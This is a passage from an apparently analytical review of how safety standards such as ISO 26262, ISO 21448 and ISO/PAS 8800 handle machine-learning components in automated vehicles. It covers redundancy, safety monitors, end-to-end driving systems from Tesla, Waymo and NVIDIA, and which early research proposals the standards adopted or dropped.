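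Some correlation between the networks' errors is likely. A pedestrian in the dark or behind a van is hard for any network that relies on a camera. All the models in Salay and Czarnecki's ensemble example learn from the same data, although the two researchers count data among the things developers can vary to make designs diverse. Even separate training sets may come from the same routes and follow the same labelling rules. Radlak and colleagues found this kind of weakness in their safety analysis of a pair of lane-detecting networks.

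Using different sensors gives developers a better reason to expect the channels to fail independently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) notes that radar can track moving objects through heavy rain or fog that obscures a camera. But developers still have to measure how correlated the channels' failures are. To show directly that two channels together miss fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, they again need about 30,000 independent pedestrians. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing only if they can justify treating the channels as independent.

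### Who checks the monitor?

Koopman and Wagner proposed a monitor/actuator pair in 2016. The "actuator" is the complex autonomy software, including its learned parts, which drives the car. The monitor is a simpler program that checks whether the driving is safe and stops the function if it isn't. The monitor carries the high ASIL, and engineers can write it as conventional software under Part 6. Koopman and Wagner still saw significant challenges in certifying the autonomy algorithms themselves, but thought this kind of architecture was "within reach".

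A car can't safely switch itself off at motorway speed, so Koopman and Wagner also suggested "safing missions", short trips to a safe stop after a failure. Backup equipment that only has to last for such a trip can be cheaper than equipment that keeps the whole function running. *Safely Entering the Deep* likewise recommended "safety cage" architectures for systems with neural networks.

A high ASIL is a reason to believe that the monitor meets its specification, but even a monitor with no bugs may catch only a small share of dangerous commands. If the driving software issues dangerous commands at a rate $\lambda$ and the monitor catches a share $c$ of them, the rest get past it at a rate of $\lambda(1-c)$.

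Some checks need almost no perception. A monitor can read the car's own speed and reject a steering angle that would make it skid. But to reject a path that leads into a pedestrian, it needs a way to detect the pedestrian. If it relies on the planner's detector, it will miss anyone that detector misses. If it uses its own radar and programmed obstacle detection, it may brake unnecessarily for drain covers. If it uses its own learned detector, developers have to assure a second learned component, this time at a high ASIL. The best answer in the early papers was the stricter requirement to detect obstacles of any kind.

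*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) presents a recent example of such a guard, which leaves an end-to-end model unchanged but checks each command against explicit traffic-safety rules. Every rule reduces to a limit on throttle, brake or steering, and if a command breaks one, the guard substitutes the closest safe command. Task success rose by 15 percent. However, the guard can apply a rule about red lights only if the vehicle has recognised that the light is red.

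### End-to-end driving on the road in 2026

In 2017, Salay and colleagues favoured machine learning where nobody can write a complete specification, but only inside the components of a programmed architecture. Tesla instead applied it to the whole driving task, replacing its programmed driving rules with an end-to-end network during 2024, first in cities and at the end of September on highways (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a similar reason for using learning in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He said the modular design had been much easier to debug, but "codifying human values was really difficult". The British company Wayve also trains a single model to do all the driving.

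Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised system for the third quarter of 2026, 67 percent more than a year before (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, 2026). By Tesla's count, the supervised fleet has driven more than 10 billion miles (Electrek, *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles*, 2026). The main safeguard in these cars is the driver, who has to keep watching a system that seldom needs help. Salay and colleagues had warned that drivers in this position can become complacent.

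Tesla's robotaxis have no such driver, and had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without one by the end of September. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would show only that the rate is below about one per million kilometres, and human drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that. Tesla has nevertheless promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

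Researchers have not yet produced a proof that could replace these safeguards. The 2026 review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* found that public evidence for the safety of end-to-end systems is still mostly benchmark scores. It predicts that practical systems will need run-time mechanisms to monitor or constrain the learned planner.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car with Level 2 assistance, has the design closest to the early patterns. Its software, supplied by NVIDIA, uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs a "classical safety stack" in parallel. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same pairing for planned Level 4 robotaxis, which need no human to take over within their operating limits.

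In NVIDIA's newer design, the classical software and a reasoning model each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described this at an industry summit in September 2026, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on the event. The design differs from a safety envelope, in which the programmed side always sets the limits. It relies heavily on the arbitration layer, which has to judge which trajectory is safer and so must itself have a reliable picture of the road.

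Waymo has taken the middle course that Salay and colleagues did not discuss. It trains its model end to end, but the model also outputs structured data, such as objects and road layout, that other software can check. Waymo, which competes with companies that rely on "pure" end-to-end designs, rejects these designs because they go straight from pixels to steering and their failures are hard to understand. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that fail.

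This layer resembles Koopman and Wagner's monitor, except that they wanted conventional software and Waymo describes its layer as "AI-based". Waymo also calls the layer independent, but in its 2025 description, the part of the model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. To the extent that the layer relies on those signals, it can share the model's mistakes.

Waymo's strongest evidence is its record on the road. In December 2025 it reported that its cars, after well over 100 million driverless miles, had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Fleet data let Waymo measure how well its cars met the abstract requirement to avoid collisions, but only after release and across a series of software versions.

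A good average can also hide a particular weakness. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from freeways after its cars had entered construction zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo then restricted freeway driving in all its markets, a step it described as temporary (AFP, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). If neither the model nor the validation layer detects that a lane is closed, a path into it can satisfy every physical limit and every traffic law that the software applies.

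## Which concerns later standards adopted

Carmakers using learned components today have far more guidance than they did when the early papers appeared. ISO has published a second edition of ISO 26262, made SOTIF a full standard and added a document on artificial intelligence, and other organisations have published their own standards. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists many more on AI in general, but six documents bear most directly on the early papers' concerns.

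### How the standards divide the work

- ISO 26262:2018 covers harm from malfunctions in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It has no separate requirements for learned components. ISO reviewed *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) in 2024 and confirmed it as it stood.
- ISO 21448:2022 is the full SOTIF standard. ISO (2022) extended its scope to every level of driving automation and named machine learning in the introduction as a technology to which its concerns particularly apply. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists an annex on the "Implications for Machine Learning".
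- ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI in any safety-related function of a vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts ISO 26262 to the malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report for all industries, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* covers risk factors, testing and protective architectures for AI.
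- UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Machine learning is one of the topics the safety case has to address.
- ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers some functions that SOTIF (ISO 21448) does not. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to it, but SOTIF does not, because the engine does not need information about the car's surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) works through a similar case, a learned component that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its model, and the developers have to decide which other parts stay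 under ISO 26262. Such a component can give a dangerously wrong estimate without any fault, and before 2024 neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF clearly covered that.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers carry it out for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and SOTIF, then give safety requirements to the AI team.

### The drafts of 2026

ISO is revising all three of its main documents. It began work on the third edition of ISO 26262 Part 6 in October 2024. The edition was still in working drafts in March 2026, and the comment period on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026), which covers ASIL-oriented analyses, closed on 3 March. The edition has since become a Draft International Standard, on which national standards bodies vote. The 12-week ballot on Part 8, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October (ISO, 2026), so it should close in early January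 2027. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), which covers hardware, reached the same stage that day.

The scope of ISO's draft of Part 6 still excludes nominal performance. It lists the usual software topics, from safety requirements to testing the embedded software, and does not mention machine learning. The method tables may have changed, but the scope suggests that ISO will leave learned components mainly to ISO/PAS 8800 and its successors.

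ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO marked it for revision in October 2025, and a working draft followed in July 2026.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. A proposal to divide it into several publicly available specifications, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), ended on 16 March. ISO is now preparing full international standards instead. On 7 October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. The new Part 2 is meant to apply to every kind of AI, and later parts can refine it for machine learning. Registration comes before any draft, so a finished standard is probably years away.

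The working group on AI has also been preparing two technical reports since June. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

### How to tell whether a standard adopted a concern

A standard has adopted a concern if it contains a definition or requirement with much the same content. If it addresses the same problem with a different kind of requirement, the concern remains in changed form. If no clause addresses the problem, the concern is absent.

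ISO publishes the definitions in ISO 21448 for free, so anyone can compare their wording with that of the papers. But it charges for the full text of ISO/PAS 8800, and the free preview is mostly the introduction and the contents list. The contents list shows which topics the standard covers, but not how much it requires on each.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) is a better source for clauses 9 to 12 of ISO/PAS 8800, which are among the most important. It restates their main requirements and applies them to a stop sign detector. Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and a member of the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this field. The eight annexes of ISO/PAS 8800 are all informative, so developers don't have to follow them.

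A later standard may agree with a paper without having been influenced by it, since many engineers were working on the same problems. But some people worked on both the papers and the standards. Simon Burton, first author of the 2017 safety case, later headed the ISO expert group on AI in road vehicles, according to Fraunhofer IKS (2023), the research institute where Burton then worked. Hawkins, Burton, Gauerhof and two others wrote the 2019 paper on confidence in test results. Koopman was the main author of UL 4600.

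The documented link to Salay and Czarnecki is weaker. The bibliography of ISO 21448:2022 includes a 2019 paper they wrote with two colleagues, but it is about estimating a model's uncertainty, not about Part 6 of ISO 26262. BSI, the British standards body, says the ISO/PAS 8800 project also took inspiration from ISO/IEC TR 5469.

By these criteria, the main concerns fared as follows:

| Concern | Where it is now | Fate |
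|---|---|---|
| Harm without a fault | ISO 21448, definitions; ISO/PAS 8800, clause 6.7 | Adopted |
| Incomplete specification | ISO 21448, definition 3.12; ISO/PAS 8800, clause 9 | Changed |
| Requirements on data | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11 | Adopted and extended |
| Distributional shift | ISO 21448, clause 13; ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 and Annex G | Changed |
| Error rates and thresholds | ISO 21448, definitions 3.1 and 3.33; ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 8.6 and 9.5.5 and Annex H | Changed |
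| Protective architectures | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 10 and Annex G | Changed |
| Safety case for a learned component | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 8 and Annex B | Adopted |
| Drivers who trust the car too much | ISO 21448, definition 3.17 and clause 8.3.5; ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14.6.3 | Changed |

### Harm without a fault

In 2022 ISO removed SOTIF's leftover note describing a hazard as "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". It adapted the definition from ISO 26262, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". Salay and colleagues had asked for a wider definition in 2017, but they wanted it in ISO 26262, where the definition stayed the same.

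The 2022 edition also describes how harm arises. A functional insufficiency is either an "insufficiency of specification" or a "performance insufficiency", which is a technical limitation such as a sensor's short range. A triggering condition activates the insufficiency. If the insufficiency is in one element of the system, the result is an "output insufficiency", which alone or combined with others can make the whole vehicle behave dangerously.

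The man in the dark coat fits this scheme well. The detector's poor accuracy on dark clothing at dusk is the performance insufficiency, the coat and the fading light are the triggering condition, and the missing detection is the output insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour begins only if the car drives on towards him. Willers and colleagues had described nearly the same sequence in 2020.

ISO's change from "triggering event" to "triggering condition" altered the meaning somewhat. An event happens at a point in time, whereas a note to the new definition allows for several conditions that develop gradually. For example, dusk, rain and a dirty lens might each be harmless alone but together hide a pedestrian.

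ISO also distinguishes between single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies. If the car relies on the camera alone, the detector's weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour and is a single-point insufficiency. The weakness is a multiple-point insufficiency if a radar would also have to miss the person. The same weakness in a network can therefore be classified differently in two cars, which is consistent with Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann's argument that the tolerable miss rate depends on the rest of the vehicle.

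ISO concedes that engineers could interpret an insufficiency as a systematic fault, but it keeps the two apart for a practical reason. The measures in ISO 26262 address departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, so they don't help when the intended function is itself inadequate.

ISO/PAS 8800 emphasizes outputs, and its scope covers "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". In ISO 21448, an output insufficiency is the effect of a functional insufficiency. Naming the effect suits learned components because developers can observe that a detector missed someone but often can't find out what in the network was responsible. They still have to look for causes, and Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers cause-and-effect chains, classes of root cause and the classification of errors by their impact on safety.

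The projects registered in October 2026 have a simpler scope, which covers risk "due to AI errors". Hawkins uses that term for errors from functional insufficiencies, random hardware failures and systematic faults in the platform, so it probably replaces all three categories of the 2024 scope. With a single term, a team would not have to classify a wrong output before starting to work on it. But the team would still need to know the cause to choose the remedy, and under ISO/PAS 8800 it must also meet ISO 26262's requirements for hardware faults and "classic systematic faults".

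### From a missing specification to safety requirements

Spanfelner and colleagues treated an incomplete specification as a break in the V model, while ISO treats it as one possible cause of harm among others. ISO describes an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour under some triggering condition. One of its examples is a system that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included the sign in the specification.

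Under this definition, a gap in the specification counts as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to harm. Developers have to search for these dangerous gaps, some of which will remain unknown, rather than complete the specification. This is more realistic than what Part 6 requires, but it doesn't help much with a detector's behaviour on individual images, because developers can't tell which of the countless images the specification doesn't cover are dangerous without testing them.

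Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 reintroduces completeness in a different sense. As Hawkins restates it, developers must specify a "complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements" that is sufficient for safety. These requirements can concern performance and robustness, so a complete set can include a limit on missed pedestrians and need not define what a pedestrian is.

Developers must be able to trace each refined requirement to its origin, which may be a safety requirement from the vehicle team, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. They must also justify the set of refined requirements as a whole. If the AI system meets its requirements only for some inputs, developers must report this to the vehicle team, which could then add a sensor or restrict where the function operates.

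*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* adds that ISO recommends using insufficiencies found in operation as a further source of requirements, so the specification of a learned component can keep growing after release.

Clause 9 also requires a definition of the input space. Hawkins divides it into a semantic part describing roads, weather and other conditions, and a syntactic part describing image size, resolution and data format. Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem is how to connect the two. A team can describe fog in words and specify the camera's resolution precisely, and still have no rule for which pixel arrays show a stop sign in fog.

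The stop sign example is easier than most perception tasks. Road traffic regulations specify what a stop sign looks like, so developers start with a definition, which they would not have for pedestrians.

### A life cycle for data

The BSI description of the original ISO/PAS 8800 project already included data quality and completeness. Clause 11 of the published document goes well beyond the requirements Salay and Czarnecki wrote in 2018. They asked developers to collect a data set and verify it against stated requirements. ISO requires a complete life cycle, in which developers analyse the safety of the data, write requirements, design and build the data set, verify and validate it, and maintain it.

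The safety analysis is the most important addition. Developers have to look for shortcomings in the data, find their root causes and determine whether the shortcomings could violate an AI safety requirement. The data set requirements must then include measures to prevent or mitigate them. The hazard studies and fault trees of Abbaspour and colleagues are methods for this kind of analysis.

Hawkins's data requirements cover relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. York's AMLAS guidance, which Hawkins helped to write, uses the same criteria, so they are one way of applying ISO/PAS 8800. The accuracy requirement covers labels, which partly fills an earlier gap. Annotators must draw each box around the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden, and reviewers check a random sample.

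The rest of the example shows how hard such requirements are to meet. The detector is for British roads, but the data set has about 52,000 images from Germany, with 43 kinds of sign. The developers remove signs that don't occur in Britain, but the data set still lacks signs that occur only in Britain, and the balance requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. They also merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class, which balances the classes without adding any images of the rare signs.

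The completeness requirement is even more demanding. It calls for data on every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins gives these features between three and four levels each, which makes

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations. If each of the 43 kinds of sign needed just one image per combination, the developers would need 74,304 images, more than the whole data set. Some combinations can't occur, but many others would need far more than one image. Hawkins's developers use synthetic rain, fog and glare to fill some of the gaps, and then have to show that the synthetic images are realistic.

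Equal numbers also conflict with the early papers' advice to give high-risk cases more weight. Missing a stop sign can be fatal, unlike missing a sign for a scenic route. Hawkins treats verification data separately and adds images of extreme conditions and of combinations that people find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. People who took no part in development create this data set, a safeguard missing from Salay and Czarnecki's requirement on dividing the data.

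### Distributional shift becomes a duty after release

Salay and Czarnecki included distributional shift in the assessment of training, but the later standards address it mainly after the car goes on sale, when developers can observe the shift.

ISO added clause 13 to SOTIF in 2022 to cover the operation phase, including what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve problems. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific to AI. It has subsections on collecting field data, evaluating the risk, taking countermeasures, and retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying the model.

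In ISO's list of headings, revalidation and reapproval come between retraining and redeployment. This addresses a concern raised in 2017 by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, who wanted every update to handle safely whatever the previous version had handled safely. The headings alone don't show whether ISO requires this of every update.

ISO names distributional shift in Annex G. The final draft of August 2024 has separate subsections on "out of distribution data" and "distributional shift", which Burton and colleagues had not distinguished in 2019. The annex is informative, so the main obligation is to monitor the system, and developers can choose how to detect a shift. Patel and Jung's results in rain suggest that this choice is difficult.

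ISO made a stricter rule for another kind of difference between training and use. Clause 10 requires developers to identify how the development environment differs from the computer in the car and evaluate the effect on safety. Salay and Czarnecki had asked for much the same, and this kind of difference was one of the five causes in the 2017 safety case.

In Hawkins's example, the relevance requirement includes the camera's mounting position, but the check Hawkins describes covers only the camera's performance and image resolution. The developers also start from a network trained for an autonomous truck because they consider the driving scenes similar enough. They retrain it, but SMILE's car and truck makers would probably have asked for more evidence.

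### Error rates without prescribed values

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to set statistical targets for insufficient models. It did not, but SOTIF adopted the idea through acceptance criteria and validation targets. An acceptance criterion defines a reasonable level of risk, for example one accident per so many kilometres, based on traffic statistics. A validation target is a value developers use to argue that they have met the criterion, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Both can be numbers, but an acceptance criterion can also be qualitative.

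ISO/PAS 8800 has subsections on the role of quantitative targets and on designing metrics and thresholds, and an annex on common performance metrics. Clause 12 requires every test case for an AI component to have pass and fail criteria, but developers must choose the values themselves. The document's introduction explains that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on what makes the remaining risk acceptable.

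The 2017 template by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann left blanks for distance, position accuracy, missed detections and false detections. Hawkins shows how a team might fill in all four, using stop signs as the example. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of frames, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in less than 1 percent of frames.

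Hawkins derives the distance from the car's speed and braking but does not give the calculation. Under the stopping formula used earlier, 80 metres is enough for speeds up to about 74 km/h, assuming a half-second reaction time and gentle braking at 3 m/s². At higher speeds, the car would have to brake harder or detect the sign sooner.

The limit on missed frames can be met by a detector that misses some signs completely. Hawkins derives the limit by converting a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles into a share of frames. A detector that finds 96 percent of stop signs in every frame and never finds the other 4 percent meets the requirement if all signs are in view for the same number of frames. On a journey with 100 stop signs, it would still miss four of them entirely. The requirement protects the car only if the misses are spread over many signs, and the recurring errors that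 Gauerhof found in pedestrian detection suggest that they often aren't.

The limit on false detections has a similar problem. At 30 camera frames a second, a rate of 1 percent means a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the software that decides whether to brake must wait for several detections of the same sign. This works well for isolated errors but not for an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

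Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This common score reflects how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. A single number makes models easier to compare, but a good result on one aspect can hide a poor result on another. Hawkins acknowledges that developers have to show that meeting the threshold guarantees all three requirements, but the example does not include that step.

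Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen model scores above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but Hawkins gives no human result for the same images, so this figure alone doesn't show that the model matches a human driver. Hu and colleagues measured where human recognition starts to suffer, and their experiments would provide a way to set a limit based on human performance.

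### Which parts of Part 6 carried over

Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive test cases using an appropriate combination of methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262. It lists the same four methods that Salay and Czarnecki had found usable, including requirements analysis and error guessing. It also requires evidence supporting confidence that the AI system has no "unintended functionality", a concern that had also led Salay and Czarnecki to demand an analysis of why tests pass or fail.

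ISO also published its own mapping, a "gap analysis" of ISO 26262 for machine learning in Annex C. In the final draft, it covers Part 4, on the system level, as well as Part 6. This partly addresses the criticism by Radlak and colleagues that earlier proposals started only at the software level.

Annex F addresses one of the questions SMILE's engineers couldn't answer, whether a neural network is a software unit or a larger component. Its title, "Identification of software units within NN-based systems", implies that such a system can contain several units. The answer affects which Part 6 methods developers apply to each piece.

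Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build a model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the standard's general effect as a shift of focus from the implementation to data and tooling. This is close to what Henriksson and colleagues advised in 2018, though clause 12 still requires tests of the finished component.

### Protective architectures as a matter of choice

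Salay and Czarnecki described particular architectures for containing a learned component's mistakes. Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the choice of architecture to developers. They must justify that the selected AI technology can fulfil its requirements and define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the remaining errors. These measures can concern the architecture, the development process or both, and developers must argue that the combination works.

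Several of the early ideas are available as options. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers "supervision with constraints", which resembles the safety envelope. It also covers ensembles, diversity, and mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to another component, as in the Simplex pattern. ISO adapted the report's redundancy patterns for road vehicles, and Annex G of ISO/PAS 8800 has a subsection on redundancy. All these patterns were known in other branches of engineering before 2016, so their inclusion is weak evidence that the car papers had influence.

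ISO/PAS 8800 also applies when AI serves as a safety mechanism. Koopman and Wagner expected engineers to write the safety monitor as conventional software. ISO/PAS 8800 allows a learned monitor, but developers then need a safety argument for it too.

ISO 21448 defines a "minimal risk condition" as a state that reduces the risk when a car can't complete its journey. The driver or the automated system may have to bring the car into that state after a failure or after detecting a functional insufficiency. The idea is close to Koopman and Wagner's "safing missions", but ISO credits the SAE's classification of driving automation.

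### The safety case moves inside the standard

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) treated compliance with a standard as only one part of the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 includes the safety case among its topics, under the name "assurance argument". ISO wants each project to have its own because general rules can't determine which risks are acceptable for every use of AI.

Clause 8 covers the structure of the argument, the categories of evidence and how to evaluate the result. Annex B contains an example, which in the final draft is a pattern for supervised learning. The draft also has a subsection on "assurance claim points", which Burton, Hawkins and their co-authors had used in 2019. But Hawkins had helped introduce the technique in 2011 for safety arguments in general, so ISO may have taken it from that older work.

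A company can no longer rely on having applied the recommended methods. It has to explain why its evidence is enough for the specific component and car, and an assessor has to judge whether the explanation is convincing. Two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same argument, as they could about the early safety cases.

ISO also requires the argument to be reviewed more than once, and Clause 14.5 covers its "continual, periodic re-evaluation" while the cars are in use. Saeeda and Abraham found outdated safety evidence, which suggests why this is needed.

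### Drivers who trust the car too much

Salay and colleagues had thought it too simple to treat a complacent driver as misuse. ISO kept the word but defined it more carefully, separating direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, for instance when a driver switches on a highway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the outcome of such behaviour worse or harder to prevent, as in ISO's example of a driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system steers.

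The more important change is that the definition of a functional insufficiency now includes an inability "to prevent or detect and mitigate" reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. A car that can't detect that its driver has stopped watching the road therefore has a functional insufficiency, even if its steering works as well as the maker promised.

ISO illustrates this with a Level 2 highway system that has a camera to monitor the driver. Harm can occur only when the driver is inattentive, some condition prevents the camera from detecting this, and another condition makes the car follow a wrong path. A maker can reduce the risk by improving either the steering or the camera. If the camera's software is a learned component, it needs the same kind of evidence as the pedestrian detector.

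ISO 21448 also lists poor design of the controls and displays as a separate cause of harm, with user confusion, overload and inattentiveness as examples. This is closer to what Salay and colleagues wanted, because it attributes the problem to the interaction between driver and car, whether or not the driver misused anything. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the subject among the measures during operation, under the heading "Safe operation guidance and misuse prevention in the field".

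## Which proposals later standards dropped or reversed

Eight proposals from the 2017 paper and the 2018 report have no full equivalent in the later standards' binding requirements, at least not in the places originally proposed.

It is hard to prove that a requirement is missing from ISO/PAS 8800, because ISO charges for the full text and Hawkins warns that the stop sign example does not address every requirement. In the table below, "not found" means the duty appears neither in the parts ISO publishes for free nor in Hawkins's restatement. Only one of the eight proposals comes close to "rejected", which would mean that ISO considered the idea and decided against it.

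| Proposal | Closest later text | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Program whatever engineers can specify (MLIN1) | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 10 | Not found |
| Do not encourage end-to-end learning | ISO/PAS 8800, introduction and clause 12 | Not found, and some carmakers do the opposite |
| Choose the most interpretable adequate model (MLMS1) | ISO/PAS 8800, Annex G | Weakened to advice |
| Show that all features are causal (MLFS1) | ISO/PAS 8800, Annex G and clause 11 | Weakened to advice |
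| Validate the reason for each test result (MLTE1) | ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 12 and 13 | Partly kept for failed tests, not found for passed ones |
| Write formal partial specifications | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 9 | Not found as a duty |
| Adapt Part 6, with ASIL-graded methods for learning | ISO/PAS 8800, introduction and Annex C | Grading close to rejected, adaptation weakened to advice |
| Widen "hazard" inside ISO 26262 | ISO 21448, definitions | Moved to another standard |

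### Programming what engineers can specify

Clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify that the AI technology they selected can fulfil its safety requirements. MLIN1 concerned an earlier question, whether a programmed component could acceptably do the job instead. Hawkins lists selecting "appropriate" AI technologies among the objectives, and an assessor could read that word as covering the earlier question, but the requirement itself concerns only capability.

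Under MLIN1, the team building the stop sign detector would first have to explain why a programmed detector wouldn't work, even though regulations specify what the sign looks like. The team could probably give a good explanation, because no regulation specifies how a bent sign looks through rain at dusk. Hawkins's developers start from a neural network and never have to explain that choice. ISO's own example is an engine control unit that uses AI to "optimize its performance", but carmakers programmed that function for decades. Under MLIN1, better performance would not have justified using AI if a programmed component could acceptably meet the safety requirement.

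Salay and Czarnecki justified MLIN1 partly by the low maturity of learned components. That reason weakens as the field matures, and the requirement could have remained after the reason no longer applied, in a standard that ISO revises only every seven years or so. Still, asking a team why it needs learning takes little effort, and a team that can't answer may not have considered the alternatives. Teams also still have an incentive to program their components, because ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to systems that use AI, and programming avoids the extra work on data sets and retraining.

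### End-to-end learning

Salay and colleagues recommended only that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. The standard is consistent with that advice, since it has no requirements for learned components. But they also argued that a safety case needs an architecture designed by engineers. ISO takes no position on this in ISO/PAS 8800, which is not limited to specific AI methods or vehicle functions.

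Some of the requirements that Hawkins restates do assume separate components. Developers must specify the steps for combining AI components into larger ones and test components individually. But individual testing applies only to components "that can be tested stand-alone", and safety analysis of the architecture's parts only "where reasonably practicable". A team with one large network could argue that it has nothing to test separately. It would then have to write pass and fail criteria for the whole driving task, which is harder. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore makes an end-to-end design harder to argue for, but doesn't advise against it.

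Regulators also treat end-to-end systems as a normal case. A United Nations working group on AI in vehicles lists them among the uses of AI for driving, alongside perception, planning and motion control, according to a summary of its draft reference document in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The list is not an endorsement, and the draft also covers risks at five stages, from specification to monitoring in use. The group was still reworking the draft in July 2026 and has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the 10th (July 2026) session* (2026).

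A rule against end-to-end learning would have been hard to apply to designs like Waymo's, whose parts are trained together but still produce intermediate outputs that engineers can check. It would also have ruled out designs regardless of their safety record. But the 2017 objection about retraining still holds for networks without intermediate outputs.

### Interpretable models and causal features

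ISO/PAS 8800 keeps interpretability as an option for developers, whereas MLMS1 would have restricted which models they could choose. Annex G of the final draft includes subsections on "attention or saliency maps", which show the parts of an image that influenced an answer, and on "interpretable latent features", which are internal quantities that a person can understand.

Hawkins's developers choose YOLO, a family of object detectors, because others have used it successfully in automated driving. They train many candidate models, keep those that meet the performance and robustness requirements, and pick the one with the best trade-off between missed and false detections. They do not consider interpretability when choosing, and they record their reasons in a log.

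Dropping MLMS1 probably changes little for camera perception. The rule allowed any model as complex as the function needed, and almost every team would have claimed to need a deep network. It would have mattered more for functions with only a few inputs. A component that estimates a battery's charge from its voltage, current and temperature might work just as well with a small model that engineers can read. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such components, but none of the requirements that Hawkins restates would make a team justify using a deep network for one.

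There is a weaker incentive to keep models simple. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into classes, partly by how well existing safety standards transfer to it. ISO notes in ISO/PAS 8800 that applying ISO 26262 is enough for some AI technology, which corresponds to Class I. A team whose model qualified could save a lot of work. However, ISO/PAS 8800 does not incorporate the classes, so the team would have to show for itself that its model qualifies.

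The closest counterpart to MLFS1 is "Verifying feature selection", another subsection of the draft's Annex G. Its title does not mention causes, and the annex is informative. Clause 11, which is binding, keeps part of MLFS1's purpose by requiring a safety analysis of the data set. For example, if a camera crew filmed busy streets at noon and empty ones at night, image brightness would correlate with pedestrians, and the analysis should reveal this shortcoming of the data. Developers can do the analysis without looking inside the network, but they will probably find only the correlations they think to check.

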